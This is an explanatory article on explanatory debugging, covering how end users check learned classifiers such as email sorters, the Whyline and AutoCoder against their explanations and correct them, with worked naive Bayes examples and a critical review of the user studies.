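# Explanatory debugging: how users check a system against its explanations and correct it

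## What explanatory debugging is and what can disagree

Explanatory debugging is a method for correcting software that has learned its behaviour from examples. The software shows the user how it reached a prediction, and the user explains back to it where the reasoning went wrong. Researchers in human-computer interaction named the method in 2010 and tried it first on programs that sort text.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes an engineer, Alice, whose email program files messages into folders for her project group, an office sports pool and individual colleagues. She wants mail from her colleague Bob to go to the sports folder if it mentions hockey, to the project folder if it concerns their current work, and to Bob's folder otherwise. Bob writes about hockey, but the program puts the message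 in Bob's folder, so Alice drags it to the sports folder.

That move could mean that mail about hockey belongs in the sports folder, or that mail from Bob does. Alice knows which she meant, but dragging the message does not convey it. If the correction mainly strengthens the link between Bob's address and the sports folder, his next message about the project may go there too.

The part of the program that sorts messages is a classifier, a learned program that assigns each item to one of several categories. Its features are the pieces of information it uses, such as the presence of a word or the sender's address. When Alice drags a message to the right folder, she gives instance-based feedback, meaning she labels a whole item without saying why. With feature-based feedback, she would tell the program which features matter and how much, such as that "hockey" counts strongly towards sports and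 Bob's address does not.

Enough labelled messages would eventually separate the sender from the topic, but Alice may not have them before the hockey season ends. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) add in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* that even many new examples may not correct the particular mistake that bothers the user.

### The user as the only judge

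In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever can tell testers whether an output is correct. For a conventional program, that may be a specification or an expert. Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) argue in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* that a personal classifier often has just one oracle, its owner, because nobody else can tell whether the owner's email is properly filed. Anyone could see that Bob's message is about hockey, but only Alice knows that she wants his hockey messages kept apart from the rest of his mail. The specialist who wrote the learning algorithm cannot find out every user's preferences.

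The argument establishes who has the authority to judge, but that person may still judge inconsistently. A user's idea of a category such as spam can change during labelling, which *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls concept evolution. Amershi (2016) reported on nine machine learning experts who labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their two sets of labels matched 81.7% of the time, and the change was statistically significant for six of the nine. So a user may think a message is misfiled today even though they would have put it in the same place last month.

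### A learned classifier as a program

The term "explanatory debugging" comes from Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues' *Explanatory Debugging* (2010). They proposed an "iterative exchange of explanations between the program and the end user". An end user is someone who uses a system without training in programming or machine learning. The program explains how it reached a decision, and the user explains what was wrong with that account. The user can also introduce features the program had never used, such as an informative two-word phrase. The researchers contrasted this with spam filters, whose users can "scold the algorithm when it is wrong" but cannot explain why it is wrong.

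A year earlier, in *Fixing the Program My Computer Learned*, Kulesza, Wong and colleagues (2009) had given a reason to call this debugging. They argued that the behaviour a system learns from its user is itself a program and, like any program, may need repair. The system learns it on the user's computer after the software has been released, so when it fails, the user is the only person there to fix it.

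The comparison with hand-written software is imperfect because a programmer can usually trace a fault to some piece of code, whereas a classifier's mistakes often stem from the examples it learned from. Groce and colleagues therefore define a "fault" by how users can correct it. If users can only add labelled examples, the fault has no particular location, and enough new examples will fix it. If they can edit features, the fault may be a missing word or a word with too little weight. On this view, a feature editor saves labour and also gives users a definite place to look for the fault.

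The plan for the US National Science Foundation project behind this work, listed in the grants database Grantome, describes the whole loop. The user notices a message that looks misfiled and asks for an explanation, then replies with a constraint, for instance that "today" is not an important word. The program redoes its predictions, the user immediately sees what changed, and the loop starts again.

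Professional programmers debug by reading code and by running it, and the 2010 design had a counterpart for each. Logic information, the counterpart of source code, is what an interface shows about the rules or weights behind the predictions. Runtime information, the counterpart of running the program, covers the program's confidence in each prediction, how the predictions are spread over the categories, and which of them changed after the last correction. The 2010 prototype, AutoCoder, offered both kinds to people labelling passages in research transcripts.

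### Naive Bayes in one word

Several early prototypes sorted text with naive Bayes, a classifier that combines how common each category is with how likely each word is in that category, treating words as independent. Kulesza and colleagues chose it in 2009 partly because spam filters commonly use it, and partly because a user who changes a word's weight gets almost exactly the value they set. Other algorithms may combine the user's weight with one they calculate, which makes the system seem to disobey the user.

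For a category *c* and a document *d*, the rule is

Pr(*c* | *d*) = Pr(*c*) × Pr(*d* | *c*) / Pr(*d*)

The first term on the right, Pr(*c*), is the share of training messages in the category, which in an email program is the relative size of the folder. The second, Pr(*d* | *c*), is the product of the probabilities of the document's words in that category, with one factor for each occurrence. The program estimates those probabilities by counting words in the messages already filed, and adds a small constant so that a word that has never appeared in a folder does not make the whole product zero. The denominator only scales the results so that they add up to one.

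In Kulesza and colleagues' 2015 example, the word "canadian" is roughly twice as likely in a message about hockey as in one about baseball. Suppose its probability is *p* in baseball mail and 2*p* in hockey mail, and the two folders are the same size. A message containing only that word then scores ½ × 2*p* = *p* for hockey and ½ × *p* = *p*/2 for baseball. Hockey's share of the total is 2/3, so the system files the message under hockey.

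Suppose hockey now makes up only a quarter of the mail. Hockey scores ¼ × 2*p* = 0.5*p* and baseball scores ¾ × *p* = 0.75*p*. The probability of hockey falls to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and the prediction changes to baseball even though the evidence from the word is the same. If "canadian" occurred twice in the message, the evidence would favor hockey four to one instead of two to one, the probability would rise to about 0.57, and the prediction would change back to hockey. Under the independence assumption, each occurrence counts as fresh evidence. "Stanley" and "Cup" would also count separately, even though the two words usually appear together.

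The same arithmetic explains Alice's trouble with dragging. When she moves Bob's message to the sports folder, every word in it adds to that folder's counts. In the 2009 prototype the vocabulary included the addresses in the message header, so the count for the sender's address would rise along with the count for "hockey". The folder also grows by one message. A feature-based correction instead changes the weight of the word she picked.

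To measure whether corrections help, researchers often use the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two simpler quantities. Precision is the share of the messages filed under hockey that really belong there. Recall is the share of all the hockey messages that the program managed to file under hockey. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Say an inbox of 100 messages contains 10 about hockey, and the program files 8 messages as hockey, 6 of them correctly. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.67. A program that filed all 100 under hockey would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 0.1 and its F1 only about 0.18.

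An F1 score requires an answer key, which is somewhat at odds with the claim that only the user can judge. In their 2015 experiment, Kulesza and colleagues used newsgroup posts already sorted into hockey and baseball, so participants were adjusting the classifier to match a shared standard rather than their own. A good score also doesn't show that the classifier's reasoning is right. If Bob were the only person writing to Alice about hockey, a classifier that relied entirely on his address could score very well until someone else wrote to her about it.

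### Behaviour, explanation and belief

In the earlier example, a quarter of the mail in the mailbox is about hockey, and one message contains only the word "canadian". The program files that message under baseball, although a chart on the screen shows the word as twice as likely in hockey mail. Alice expected hockey. Any two of three things can disagree here: what the program does, how the explanation describes it, and what Alice believes about it.

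Her belief is part of a mental model, the working idea of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict it. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes functional models, which are enough to operate a system, from structural models, which cover how and why it works. Knowing how to use a computer will not help much with one that won't turn on, and debugging a classifier likewise requires some structural knowledge.

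Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, borrowed two standards for explanations from formal logic. Soundness is how far everything in an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). A designer can vary one without the other. Alice's chart is sound, because the word really is twice as likely in hockey mail, but it is incomplete if it leaves out the folder sizes. A caption attributing the decision to the word "canadian" would be unsound, since that word counted against baseball. The two faults are harder to separate in practice than in logic. Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap*, a position paper on language models, argue that missing information itself distorts the truth. Alice's chart could therefore mislead her even if all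 its numbers are correct.

The 2013 study has a real example of each mismatch. The music recommender in the study chose songs by combining 100 decision trees, each a branching series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness.

*The explanation is untrue to the system.* Some participants received sheets based on a single tree with one feature, which the researchers had fitted to imitate the output of the recommender's hundred trees. One sheet listed danceability as the only feature behind a recommendation and marked tempo, energy and loudness as unused. This was true of the single tree but did not describe how the recommender worked.

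*The explanation is true and the user misreads it.* Another participant had the most accurate sheets in the study, which showed several of the real trees, and still named loudness as the reason for a recommendation. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) treat it as a general hazard that people infer incorrect information an explanation never conveyed. They propose pairing explanations to counter this.

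*The user holds a belief that no explanation has corrected.* Everyone in the 2013 study had a complete list of the song features available to the recommender, yet they all assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the tone of the singer's voice. One participant had read the list several times before asking whether the computer had access to the lyrics, and dropped the idea only after reading it again. Kulesza and colleagues noted in 2012 that mental models can be hard to change even when people know of evidence against them. Alice's blind spot is common. In the 2015 experiment with EluciDebug, a prototype that showed users a chart of folder sizes, participants averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on questions about the effect of those sizes.

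All these cases can look the same to Alice, as a prediction that makes no sense. She has to inspect different things to tell them apart. She can test the chart against the program by removing "canadian" from the message and watching the confidence figure. If the word has the effect shown in the chart, the probability of hockey will drop from 0.4 to 0.25. If the figure doesn't change, the chart is false. This test requires runtime information and a way to try a changed message. Logic information alone isn't enough, because its accuracy is what she is testing.

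If the chart passes, she should reread the explanation for anything she skipped. If the folder sizes are there, the error was in her reading. If they are missing, she will have to look at the folders themselves.

She can test her belief on a new message by predicting, before she sees the result, where the program will put it and saying why. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for a US defence research programme, regard such prediction tasks, combined with interviews, as a promising way to study mental models. She needs to give a reason because, with two folders, a blind guess has a fair chance of being right. Kulesza and colleagues (2015) therefore graded only the reasons their participants gave, not the folders they predicted. A wrong prediction is also ambiguous, because someone who correctly reads a false explanation can make the same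 mistake as someone who misreads a true one.

The explanation may also be accurate, and Alice may understand it but still want the message under hockey. In that case the program needs correcting, and how she corrects it depends on what she thinks is wrong. If she blames the word "canadian", she can raise it from twice as likely in hockey mail to more than three times as likely, which is enough to move this message. The program would still put other messages with only weak signs of hockey under baseball, because that folder is larger.

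## Asking a program why: the Whyline and an email sorter

When Alice tests a chart by deleting "canadian" from a message, she has to guess which word to try. Programmers face the same problem on a larger scale, because most debugging tools make them choose a line of code to inspect before they show anything. *Debugging Reinvented* (Ko and Myers, 2008) reports that in several studies, developers' first guesses about the cause of a failure were wrong almost 90% of the time.

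Four years earlier, Ko and Myers's *Designing the Whyline* (2004) had proposed starting from the program's output instead. The user points to something a program did or failed to do and asks why, and the Whyline works out an answer from a recording of the run. The first version was part of a programming environment, also called Alice, in which people build animated 3D worlds by dragging tiles of code into place.

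### A question that rests on a false belief

One participant in Ko and Myers's study, whom they call Ellen, was building a Pac-Man game. She had written code to shrink Pac if the ghost touched him while chasing him. She ran the game and steered Pac into the ghost, but Pac stayed the same size.

Ellen pressed a button labelled "why". A menu offered "why did" and "why didn't", each listing the objects that had changed or could have changed during the run. She opened "why didn't", selected Pac and looked through the things her code might have made him do. As she moved the mouse over each entry, the editor highlighted the code behind it, so she could check that she was asking about the right instruction. She chose "why didn't Pac resize .5?", meaning a change to half size.

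The answer was a short timeline. It showed that the condition for shrinking Pac had been false because the big dot's "isEaten" property was true. In this game, the ghost runs away from Pac for five seconds after he eats the big dot. Ellen dragged a cursor along the timeline, which returned every object to its state at that moment, and realised that Pac had eaten the dot before he met the ghost. Her code had done what she wrote it to do, but she was mistaken about what had happened in the run. Without the answer, she might have looked for a fault that did not exist.

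Ellen was right that Pac had not shrunk, but people also ask why something didn't happen when in fact it did. They might ask why a button did nothing when it ran its code without any visible effect. The correct answer is then that the event happened. Participants made this mistake in 7 of the 24 questions they asked with the Whyline. Another 5 questions were about events that could never have happened, as when someone had written the code for eating the big dot but nothing that called it. Sometimes the menu alone was enough to reveal a mistake, as when one participant looked for questions about a particular dot, found none, and realised that she had mixed up two dots.

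The tool can answer in these ways because it logs the values that the program assigns and uses, and analyses the code to find what else could have happened, which it needs to fill the "why didn't" menu. The explanation therefore seldom disagrees with the behaviour, so the user is left to correct either the code or their own belief. The answers are sound but deliberately incomplete. For a "why did" question, the timeline includes at most two of the conditions that led to the event, and the user double-clicks to see earlier causes.

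### How much the Whyline helped

Ko and Myers compared two groups of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student had 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game with six requirements. Four students worked without the Whyline in an earlier study, and five later worked with it. Six of the same bugs turned up in both groups. Diagnosing them took 934 seconds in total without the Whyline and 120 seconds with it, a 7.8-fold difference. The students with the Whyline also met more requirements, an average of 3.2 compared with 2.25.

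The factor of nearly eight comes from only six pairs of debugging times. The researchers could compare only bugs that occurred in both groups, and they kept improving the tool between sessions. The first participant's version had no "why didn't" questions. He called it "useless", and it helped with none of his three questions. The fifth participant found the tool useful for all five of their questions.

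The Java version, meant for professional programmers, records the whole run first and lets the user ask questions afterwards. In one of Ko and Myers's examples, a painting program draws a line in the wrong colour. The user finds that moment in the recording, clicks on the line and asks why it has that colour. A follow-up question leads to the code that created the colour, where the user can see that the program took the blue value from the green slider. Programmers without the tool had needed a median of 10 minutes to find this bug. Most had searched the code for the word "color", which appears 62 times in nine files. On this task, novices with the Whyline were about twice as fast as experts without it.

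*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) reports a better-controlled test. Twenty master's students in software engineering worked on two real bug reports from ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used the same interface with a conventional debugger, which pauses the program at lines the user selects. The first task was to find the code behind a checkbox that the developers wanted to remove. All ten students with the Whyline succeeded, compared with three of the others, and the Whyline group took about half as long. The second task was to find out why a list left out classes that shared a name with another class. Four students succeeded with the Whyline and none without it.

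None of the students knew ArgoUML's code, and neither group could edit the program and run it again, as programmers often do when debugging. The gap between the two groups might be different for people working on their own code with their usual tools. On the second bug, students who reached the right code still needed considerable time to see what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers concluded that the Whyline helps people find a faulty method but does not explain why it is faulty, because it has no information about the program's intended behaviour. Only the user can supply that information, just as only Alice knows where she wants Bob's hockey mail.

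### Corrections that the program seemed to ignore

A Whyline answer leads to a line of code, which the programmer then edits. A learned email sorter has no such line because its behaviour depends on thousands of numbers, one for each combination of word and folder. The designers of a "why" tool for email therefore had to decide what an answer should point to and how the user could change it.

A team at Oregon State University began with a pen-and-paper study. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues published it in 2007 in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, and *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (2009) gave the full account. Thirteen people without a computer science background received printed emails from the energy company Enron, whose staff mail is publicly available for research. Each printout showed the folder a program had chosen and explained the choice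 with a rule, a list of influential words or a similar email. Participants could write any correction they liked on the printouts.

The 13 participants made 331 suggestions. In 53% of these they wanted the program to use different words, and in 12% to give a word more or less weight. Others were harder to turn into a setting, such as treating a first and last name as a unit or filing a reply with the message it answered. Nine participants found the rules easiest to understand. The word lists also did fairly well, but they included words that counted against the chosen folder, which puzzled people.

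Getting an algorithm to use the corrections was harder than collecting them. Stumpf and colleagues first turned them into constraints, such as requiring a certain word to count in favour of a certain folder. On average, this sorted messages less accurately than simply retraining the program on the corrected folders, by about 5% with corrections to the word lists and about 3% with corrections to the similar messages. Participants often chose words the program already relied on, such as "enron" for the Enron News folder, and some constraints pushed the classifier's other settings to poor values.

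The team's next method, user co-training, treated the user's chosen words as a second classifier. In *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues built it into an email program and tried it with 43 students. The program scored each unfiled message by adding up the user's weights for the words in it. If a user had given "resume" a weight of 2.0 for the Resumes folder and "server" a weight of 1.2 for Systems, a message with both words would score 0.8 higher for Resumes. The program took the ten messages with the largest differences, labelled each with its higher-scoring folder and used them as extra examples to train naive Bayes, the main classifier. The user's weights therefore affected that classifier only indirectly, and a word's final weight depended on both the user and the program's own calculation.

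The researchers had usable logs from 30 of the 43 students. For 60% of those 30, word corrections made the sorting more accurate than folder corrections alone. The changes in accuracy ranged from a 47% loss to a 45% gain. Sixteen of the 43 students said the program learned too little from their corrections. Twelve complained that it learned too much, because a small change to one word could send most of the inbox to a single folder. The researchers called this problem the "wall of red" because the program marked in red every message whose folder had changed.

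Because the blended weights did not seem to follow users' corrections, Kulesza and colleagues replaced user co-training with ordinary naive Bayes in their next prototype. However, a program that keeps to the user's weights applies bad corrections along with good ones. In the paper study, participants who disagreed with the program's choice of folder were wrong about a fifth of the time, judging by where the mail's original owner had filed it. Users' complaints about the blended weights are a good reason to make corrections predictable, but they do not show that keeping to users' weights makes sorting more accurate.

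### Nine questions and an editable answer

The new prototype looked like an ordinary email program with two extra panes, one for written answers and one for charts. To decide which questions it should accept, Kulesza and colleagues wrote a small grammar with slots for a question word, a verb, a subject (such as a message, folder or word) and a situation (such as a message's current folder), plus optional modifiers like "this" or "recent". The grammar could produce "Why will this message be filed to Enron News?", along with many questions that made little sense.

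The researchers then removed questions about impossible events. A message can change folders, for example, but a word cannot. They also removed questions that had nothing to do with debugging, as well as rewordings of other questions. "How can I make this happen?" went because the answer to "Why didn't this happen?" usually covers it. Nine questions remained:

- Four concern the folder for one message. The user can ask why it will go to Personal, why it won't go to Bankruptcy, why the program is undecided, or why the user can't get it into Systems.
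- Three concern the effects of a correction: why this message turned red, why so many did, and why recent changes had no effect on this one.
- Two concern words: why "banking" matters to the Bankruptcy folder, and why the display leaves out some important words.

The folders and words here are examples, and the program filled in whichever ones the user had selected. All nine questions had written answers. The three about why a message will go to a folder, why it won't, and why a word matters also opened a chart.

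In the chart, every word has a bar that slides between "Required" at the top and "Forbidden" at the bottom. Its position shows how likely the word is to appear in a message in that folder. The bar is half as tall as the scale. For a word with a probability of 0.3, the bar extends from the middle line 30% of the way up to Required and 70% of the way down to Forbidden.

The lower half is there because this version of naive Bayes also counts missing words as evidence. It checks whether each word in its vocabulary is in the message, and ignores repeats. Suppose "resume" appears in 80% of the messages in Resumes and 5% of those in Systems. A message without the word gets a factor of 0.2 for Resumes and 0.95 for Systems, so its absence alone favours Systems by almost five to one. People in the earlier paper study had struggled to see how a missing word could matter, and the team used the two-ended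 bar to show it.

If the user asks why a message won't go to a certain folder, the chart shows two bars for each word, one for the predicted folder and one for the folder the user asked about. An arrow above the bars, between the two folder names, shows which folder is more probable. Its angle depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so it can swing from one folder to the other as the user moves the bars.

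In an example from Kulesza and colleagues, the program assigns a message about Systems to the Resumes folder. The user asks why the message won't go to Systems and sees that "please" has equal importance for both folders. She rarely sees "please" in mail from the Systems group, so she drags down the bar for its importance to Systems. A darker bar marks the old position. The program immediately recalculates its predictions for the whole inbox and highlights in red any message whose predicted folder has changed. After this one edit, it still assigns the original message to Resumes.

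Her correction could have made things worse for this message. Suppose "please" had a probability of 0.4 in both folders and she lowered it to 0.1 for Systems. If the message doesn't contain the word, its factor for Systems rises from 0.6 to 0.9, which helps. If it does contain the word, the factor falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the message becomes less likely to go to Systems, even if she is right about how her colleagues write.

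In this design, users repair the program through the same chart that explains it. Kulesza and colleagues argued in 2009 that the answers therefore had to replace source code, and they rejected versions of the chart that left out details. As a result, the chart contained thousands of words. Folder sizes also affect the predictions, but they appeared only as message counts beside the folder names, not as bars, because all the folders started out the same size.

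### What users struggled with

To see where people would get stuck, the team recruited 22 students with email experience but no computer science background. They worked in 11 pairs so they would talk through their reasoning. After a 20-minute tutorial, each pair imagined they were colleagues at Enron with a shared mailbox. Five folders held 20 messages each, and the inbox held another 50. The pairs had 40 minutes to file as many of the inbox messages as they could while improving the program's later predictions. Dragging a message to a folder didn't train the classifier, which encouraged them to use the bars.

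Using categories from Ko's earlier work on novice programmers, the researchers counted barriers in the recordings, meaning moments when someone was unsure how to proceed or surprised by the result. The pairs met an average of 29 barriers per session (range 7 to 66) and filed only about 16 messages. Barriers were as common at the end of a session as at the beginning, so practice during those 40 minutes did not seem to help.

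About 40% of the barriers concerned which word or message to change. One pair who wanted to fix a prediction considered "interview", "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn, and found a reason to doubt each. In almost a fifth of cases, one barrier of this kind led straight to another. Ko's novice programmers had struggled more with how to use their tools and how to make sense of the results. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that this is because a programming language has a few constructs that do different things, whereas their chart repeated a single construct, the bar, thousands of times. Users understood the bars easily but had trouble deciding which one to move.

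Another 28% of the barriers concerned how changes interact. One participant set "resume" to Required and could not see why the prediction stayed the same. More often, a change affected too many messages. If a pair worked on one folder at a time, that folder soon had far more messages than the others, and the classifier started sending most of the inbox there. A few corrections sometimes misfiled dozens of messages. The researchers called this the popularity effect and traced it mainly to the other folders, which had too few examples for the classifier to learn what their mail had in common. New messages had to match those few examples closely to be filed there, and most did not. Adjusting a small folder's words to fix the problem could make it worse.

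The study was exploratory. It can show that these difficulties occur and what they look like, and the large share of barriers about choosing words is a useful warning to designers. But it had no control group doing the same task without the questions, so it cannot show whether asking "why" helped. The total of 29 barriers is also hard to judge without another tool to compare it with. The researchers did not measure whether the classifier improved, because participants were sorting strangers' mail and had no correct answers to aim for. Participants' median rating of how well they had done was 3 out of 5. Kulesza and colleagues cite a separate experiment by their group, on a less subjective task, in which people who marked important features got significantly more accurate results than people who only labelled examples. That supports feature-based feedback, but the experiment did not test the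 nine questions.

The findings on gender need even more caution. Each pair was either two women or two men. The six pairs of women met an average of 33 barriers, against 24 for the five pairs of men, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference in barriers about choosing a word, 14 against 9, was significant, but it was one of several comparisons in a very small sample. The women had started with less confidence in their ability to do the task, and less confident pairs met more barriers. The women also considered more distinct words, 106 against 62, which gave them more chances to be unsure about one. The study cannot separate gender from confidence or working style, and the researchers called for a larger experiment.

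Participants often wanted different information from what the prototype offered. Of their requests, 42% were for concrete advice on fixing the program's logic, including which word to change, by how much, and what would happen if they did. Requests for explanations of the program's current logic, which the nine questions were mainly meant to provide, came second. A user can understand why a message is in the wrong folder and still not know which of several thousand bars to move. Participants also complained that the written answers were too general and hardly changed from one message to the next.

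The program could give some of this advice. Kulesza and colleagues suggested calculating how far each word's weight would have to move to change the message's folder, and hiding the words that would make little or no difference. This would shorten the search, but many combinations of changes can move the same message, and the calculation does not show which would sort future mail best. Hiding words from the chart while the classifier still used them would also conflict with the team's rule that an explanation should not conceal how the program works. Another option was to keep only the few hundred most predictive words. This might remove a rare word that identifies the current message, so users would need a way to put words back, as they later had in EluciDebug.

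## AutoCoder: seeing the rules against seeing their effects

The email study could not show whether users gained more from seeing the weight of each word or from seeing which messages had changed folder. The same team built several versions of AutoCoder, its 2010 prototype, so that some people saw more of the program's rules and others saw more of the rules' effects.

AutoCoder worked on research transcripts. Social scientists often divide a transcript of what people said during a study into short segments and give each one a code, such as the label "Seeking Information". This takes hours. A program that learned from the first few coded segments and coded the rest could save much of that time.

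Such a program has little coded text to learn from. Most studies have few participants, and researchers design codes around their own questions, so they rarely reuse a whole set from an earlier project. An older program, TagHelper, could be highly accurate if it had plenty of coded text, but producing that text is the work people want to avoid. Kulesza and colleagues hoped that users could make up for the shortage by explaining their codes to the program. These explanations had to be quick, because a user who spends too long on corrections might as well code everything by hand.

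Language models have since made the shortage less serious, because they can work from a codebook, a written list of the codes and what they mean. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) used a model to label 17,407 chatbot messages this way. On a sample that a person checked, agreement between person and model ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But results vary with the material, as *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) notes, and someone still has to check them.

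### Correcting transcripts on paper

Before building anything, the team studied how people would naturally explain a coding mistake to a computer. The participants were nine psychology and human-computer interaction students. None had experience with machine learning, though five had coded transcripts before. The researchers gave them printed transcripts from a study of people debugging spreadsheets and told them that a computer had done the coding. In fact, a researcher had done it by hand, using four codes: Seeking Information, Information Gained, Information Lost and None. The team had then changed 30% of the codes at random to create mistakes for the participants to find.

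For the first 30 minutes the printouts had no explanations, and participants marked their corrections in pen or coloured pencil while talking through their reasons. For the last 20 minutes they used printouts with explanations modelled on the Whyline's answers. These gave two reasons for each segment's code and two against each of the other three codes.

Participants often judged a segment as a whole. When they mentioned words, they talked about combinations more than single words. One participant called "why does" a key phrase for spotting someone who is seeking information. Participants referred 44 times to a relationship between words or segments, such as one passage continuing another, and 34 times they chose a code by ruling out the rest. No designer could build in every possible phrase and link between segments beforehand, because there are far too many and most are irrelevant. The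 team concluded that users should be able to add the few that matter.

Participants assumed the computer reasoned much more simply than they did. At first, almost all of them thought it looked for single keywords, and nearly half thought it used punctuation. Only two mentioned combinations of words, one mentioned relationships, and nobody thought a missing word could count as evidence. After working with the explanations, seven believed that the sequence of segments mattered, five that the computer used combinations of words, and five that it used probabilities.

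So explanations can change what people believe about a system, at least when they formed the belief less than an hour earlier. Older beliefs can be harder to change. The study also can't show that the new beliefs were more accurate, because no program had produced the codes.

Participants who noticed the probabilities tended to read them as fixed rules. One said that the computer "goes with the code with the strongest keyword or situation". The educational researcher Clifford Konold had called this habit the outcome approach, in which people treat a probability as a yes-or-no forecast. Suppose 70% of segments with a question mark are cases of seeking information. A program with no other evidence will give that code to every segment with a question mark and be wrong about three times in ten. Someone who takes the question mark for a rule will see each of those errors as a malfunction, and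 may try to fix evidence that is usually right.

### Rules, predictions and one highlighted phrase

AutoCoder used the same four codes. Once the user had coded three segments, the program predicted codes for all the others, using a variant of naive Bayes that could also take neighbouring segments into account. Every segment the user coded or recoded became a training example. The user and the program exchanged explanations through seven displays, which the team sorted into logic and runtime information. Three appeared in every version of the prototype because the team considered them the minimum needed to correct the program.

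| Display | What the user saw | Kind | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine explanation | The features with most influence on a prediction, expandable to a full list | Logic | All |
| User suggestion | Rules that the user had added | Logic | All |
| Absence explanation | Missing features that counted towards a code | Logic | Logic, combined |
| Impact count | The number of segments a rule could affect | Logic | Logic, combined |
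| Change marker | A black dot beside each prediction that had just changed | Runtime | All |
| Confidence chart | A pie chart of the probability of each code for a segment | Runtime | Runtime, combined |
| Popularity bar | The share of each code among the user's own labels, next to its share among the predictions | Runtime | Runtime, combined |

The wording of the rules reflected the paper study. An absence explanation might read: the absence of "?" often means that a segment is "Info Gained". The word "often" was meant to discourage people from reading a tendency as a fixed rule. The popularity bar was a response to the popularity effect in the email study.

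A screenshot in *End-User Feature Labeling* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011) shows a user correcting AutoCoder by highlighting the phrase "let me look" as a sign that the speaker is seeking information. A classifier that treats each word separately could easily miss this, because "look" also appears when people have just found what they wanted ("look, there it is"). AutoCoder adds the whole phrase to its features, with a high weight for Seeking Information, and marks it with a picture of a person to distinguish it from the machine's own rules. The user can delete it later if it doesn't work well.

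The program then recalculates its predictions. Suppose two other segments contain the phrase and, for simplicity, only two codes are possible. The program had given the first segment a 60% chance of Information Gained and a 40% chance of Seeking Information, and the second 90% and 10%. If the new feature makes Seeking Information four times as likely relative to the other code, the first segment's odds of Seeking Information go from 40:60 to 160:60, or about 73%, so its predicted code changes. The second segment's odds go from 10:90 to 40:90, or about 31%, so its code stays the same.

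Each display would show the user something different about this correction. The impact count would include both segments, because both contain the phrase. A black dot would appear beside the first segment only, and would fade as the user made further changes that did not affect its prediction. The pie charts would change for both, so a user who had them could see that the correction affected the second segment even though its code stayed the same. In the popularity bar, the share of predictions for Seeking Information would grow slightly.

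### Four versions and 74 people

For the second study, the team recruited 74 students and local residents. None knew about machine learning algorithms, and only one had coded transcripts before. After a 30-minute tutorial, each person spent half an hour coding a transcript with one version of AutoCoder, then coded a second transcript with another version. The basic version had the three common displays. The logic version added absence explanations and impact counts, the runtime version added confidence charts and the popularity bar, and the combined version had all of these features.

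The researchers trained two classifiers on each person's work. One learned only from the codes the person had assigned or changed, and the other also learned from the words and phrases the person had highlighted. The difference between their F1 scores shows what the explanations added to ordinary labelling.

Explanations raised F1 by an average of 18% with the runtime version, a statistically significant gain. They made no significant difference with the basic, logic and combined versions, where many people's corrections did more harm than good.

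Even with the runtime version, the relative change in F1 ranged from a loss of 33% to a gain of 204%. A classifier that rose from 0.25 to 0.76, for example, would have gained 204%. A few people whose classifiers started out poor could therefore have raised the average of 18% considerably, and someone using the runtime version had no assurance that their own corrections would help.

Participants' opinions partly matched these results. Significantly more participants rated the confidence charts helpful than if ratings had been evenly spread, and by a similar test, they rated the absence explanations and impact counts unhelpful. One participant said of the impact count, "The number in the circle means nothing to me." The logic version was the most frustrating and took the most effort, and few people preferred it. But the combined version was more popular than the runtime version, even though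 its users' explanations had not improved their classifiers.

### Is it better to watch the program than to read its rules?

The study gives some support to the idea that people correct a program better when they watch what it does than when they read how it makes its predictions, but it did not compare the two directly. All participants could read the most influential features behind each prediction and saw dots beside the predictions that changed. People with the runtime version had rules as well as effects, so at most the result shows that more runtime information helped people who already had some information about both.

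The combined version fits the idea less well. It contained everything in the runtime version, so if confidence charts and popularity bars were enough to improve corrections, its users should have benefited too. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that so many displays may have confused them. That is plausible, but it would mean that the amount of information on the screen mattered as well as the kind.

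Another limitation is that the team tested each version against label-only training but reported no direct test of whether the versions' F1 gains differed. One version can pass a significance test while another falls just short, even if the true difference between them is small.

The displays varied in quality. Absence explanations require people to treat a missing word as evidence, which participants in the team's earlier studies had also found difficult. The impact count, which many people ignored, is an odd example of logic information because it shows how widely a rule applies. Presenting the same facts more clearly might have worked better. Among the runtime displays, the popularity bar addressed a known fault, the program's tendency to overuse a common code, and it may have helped for that reason alone. The researchers left open whether their result came from the difference between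 logic and runtime information or from the way these displays presented it.

Some of the harm may have come from AutoCoder's learning algorithm, which gave users' features a high weight, so a poorly chosen phrase could do a lot of damage. In a follow-up experiment, Wong and colleagues asked 43 people to highlight any text they thought would help a program sort newsgroup posts into computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Each person had 12 minutes and 24 posts already labeled with the correct topic. The researchers then gave the same highlights to different algorithms.

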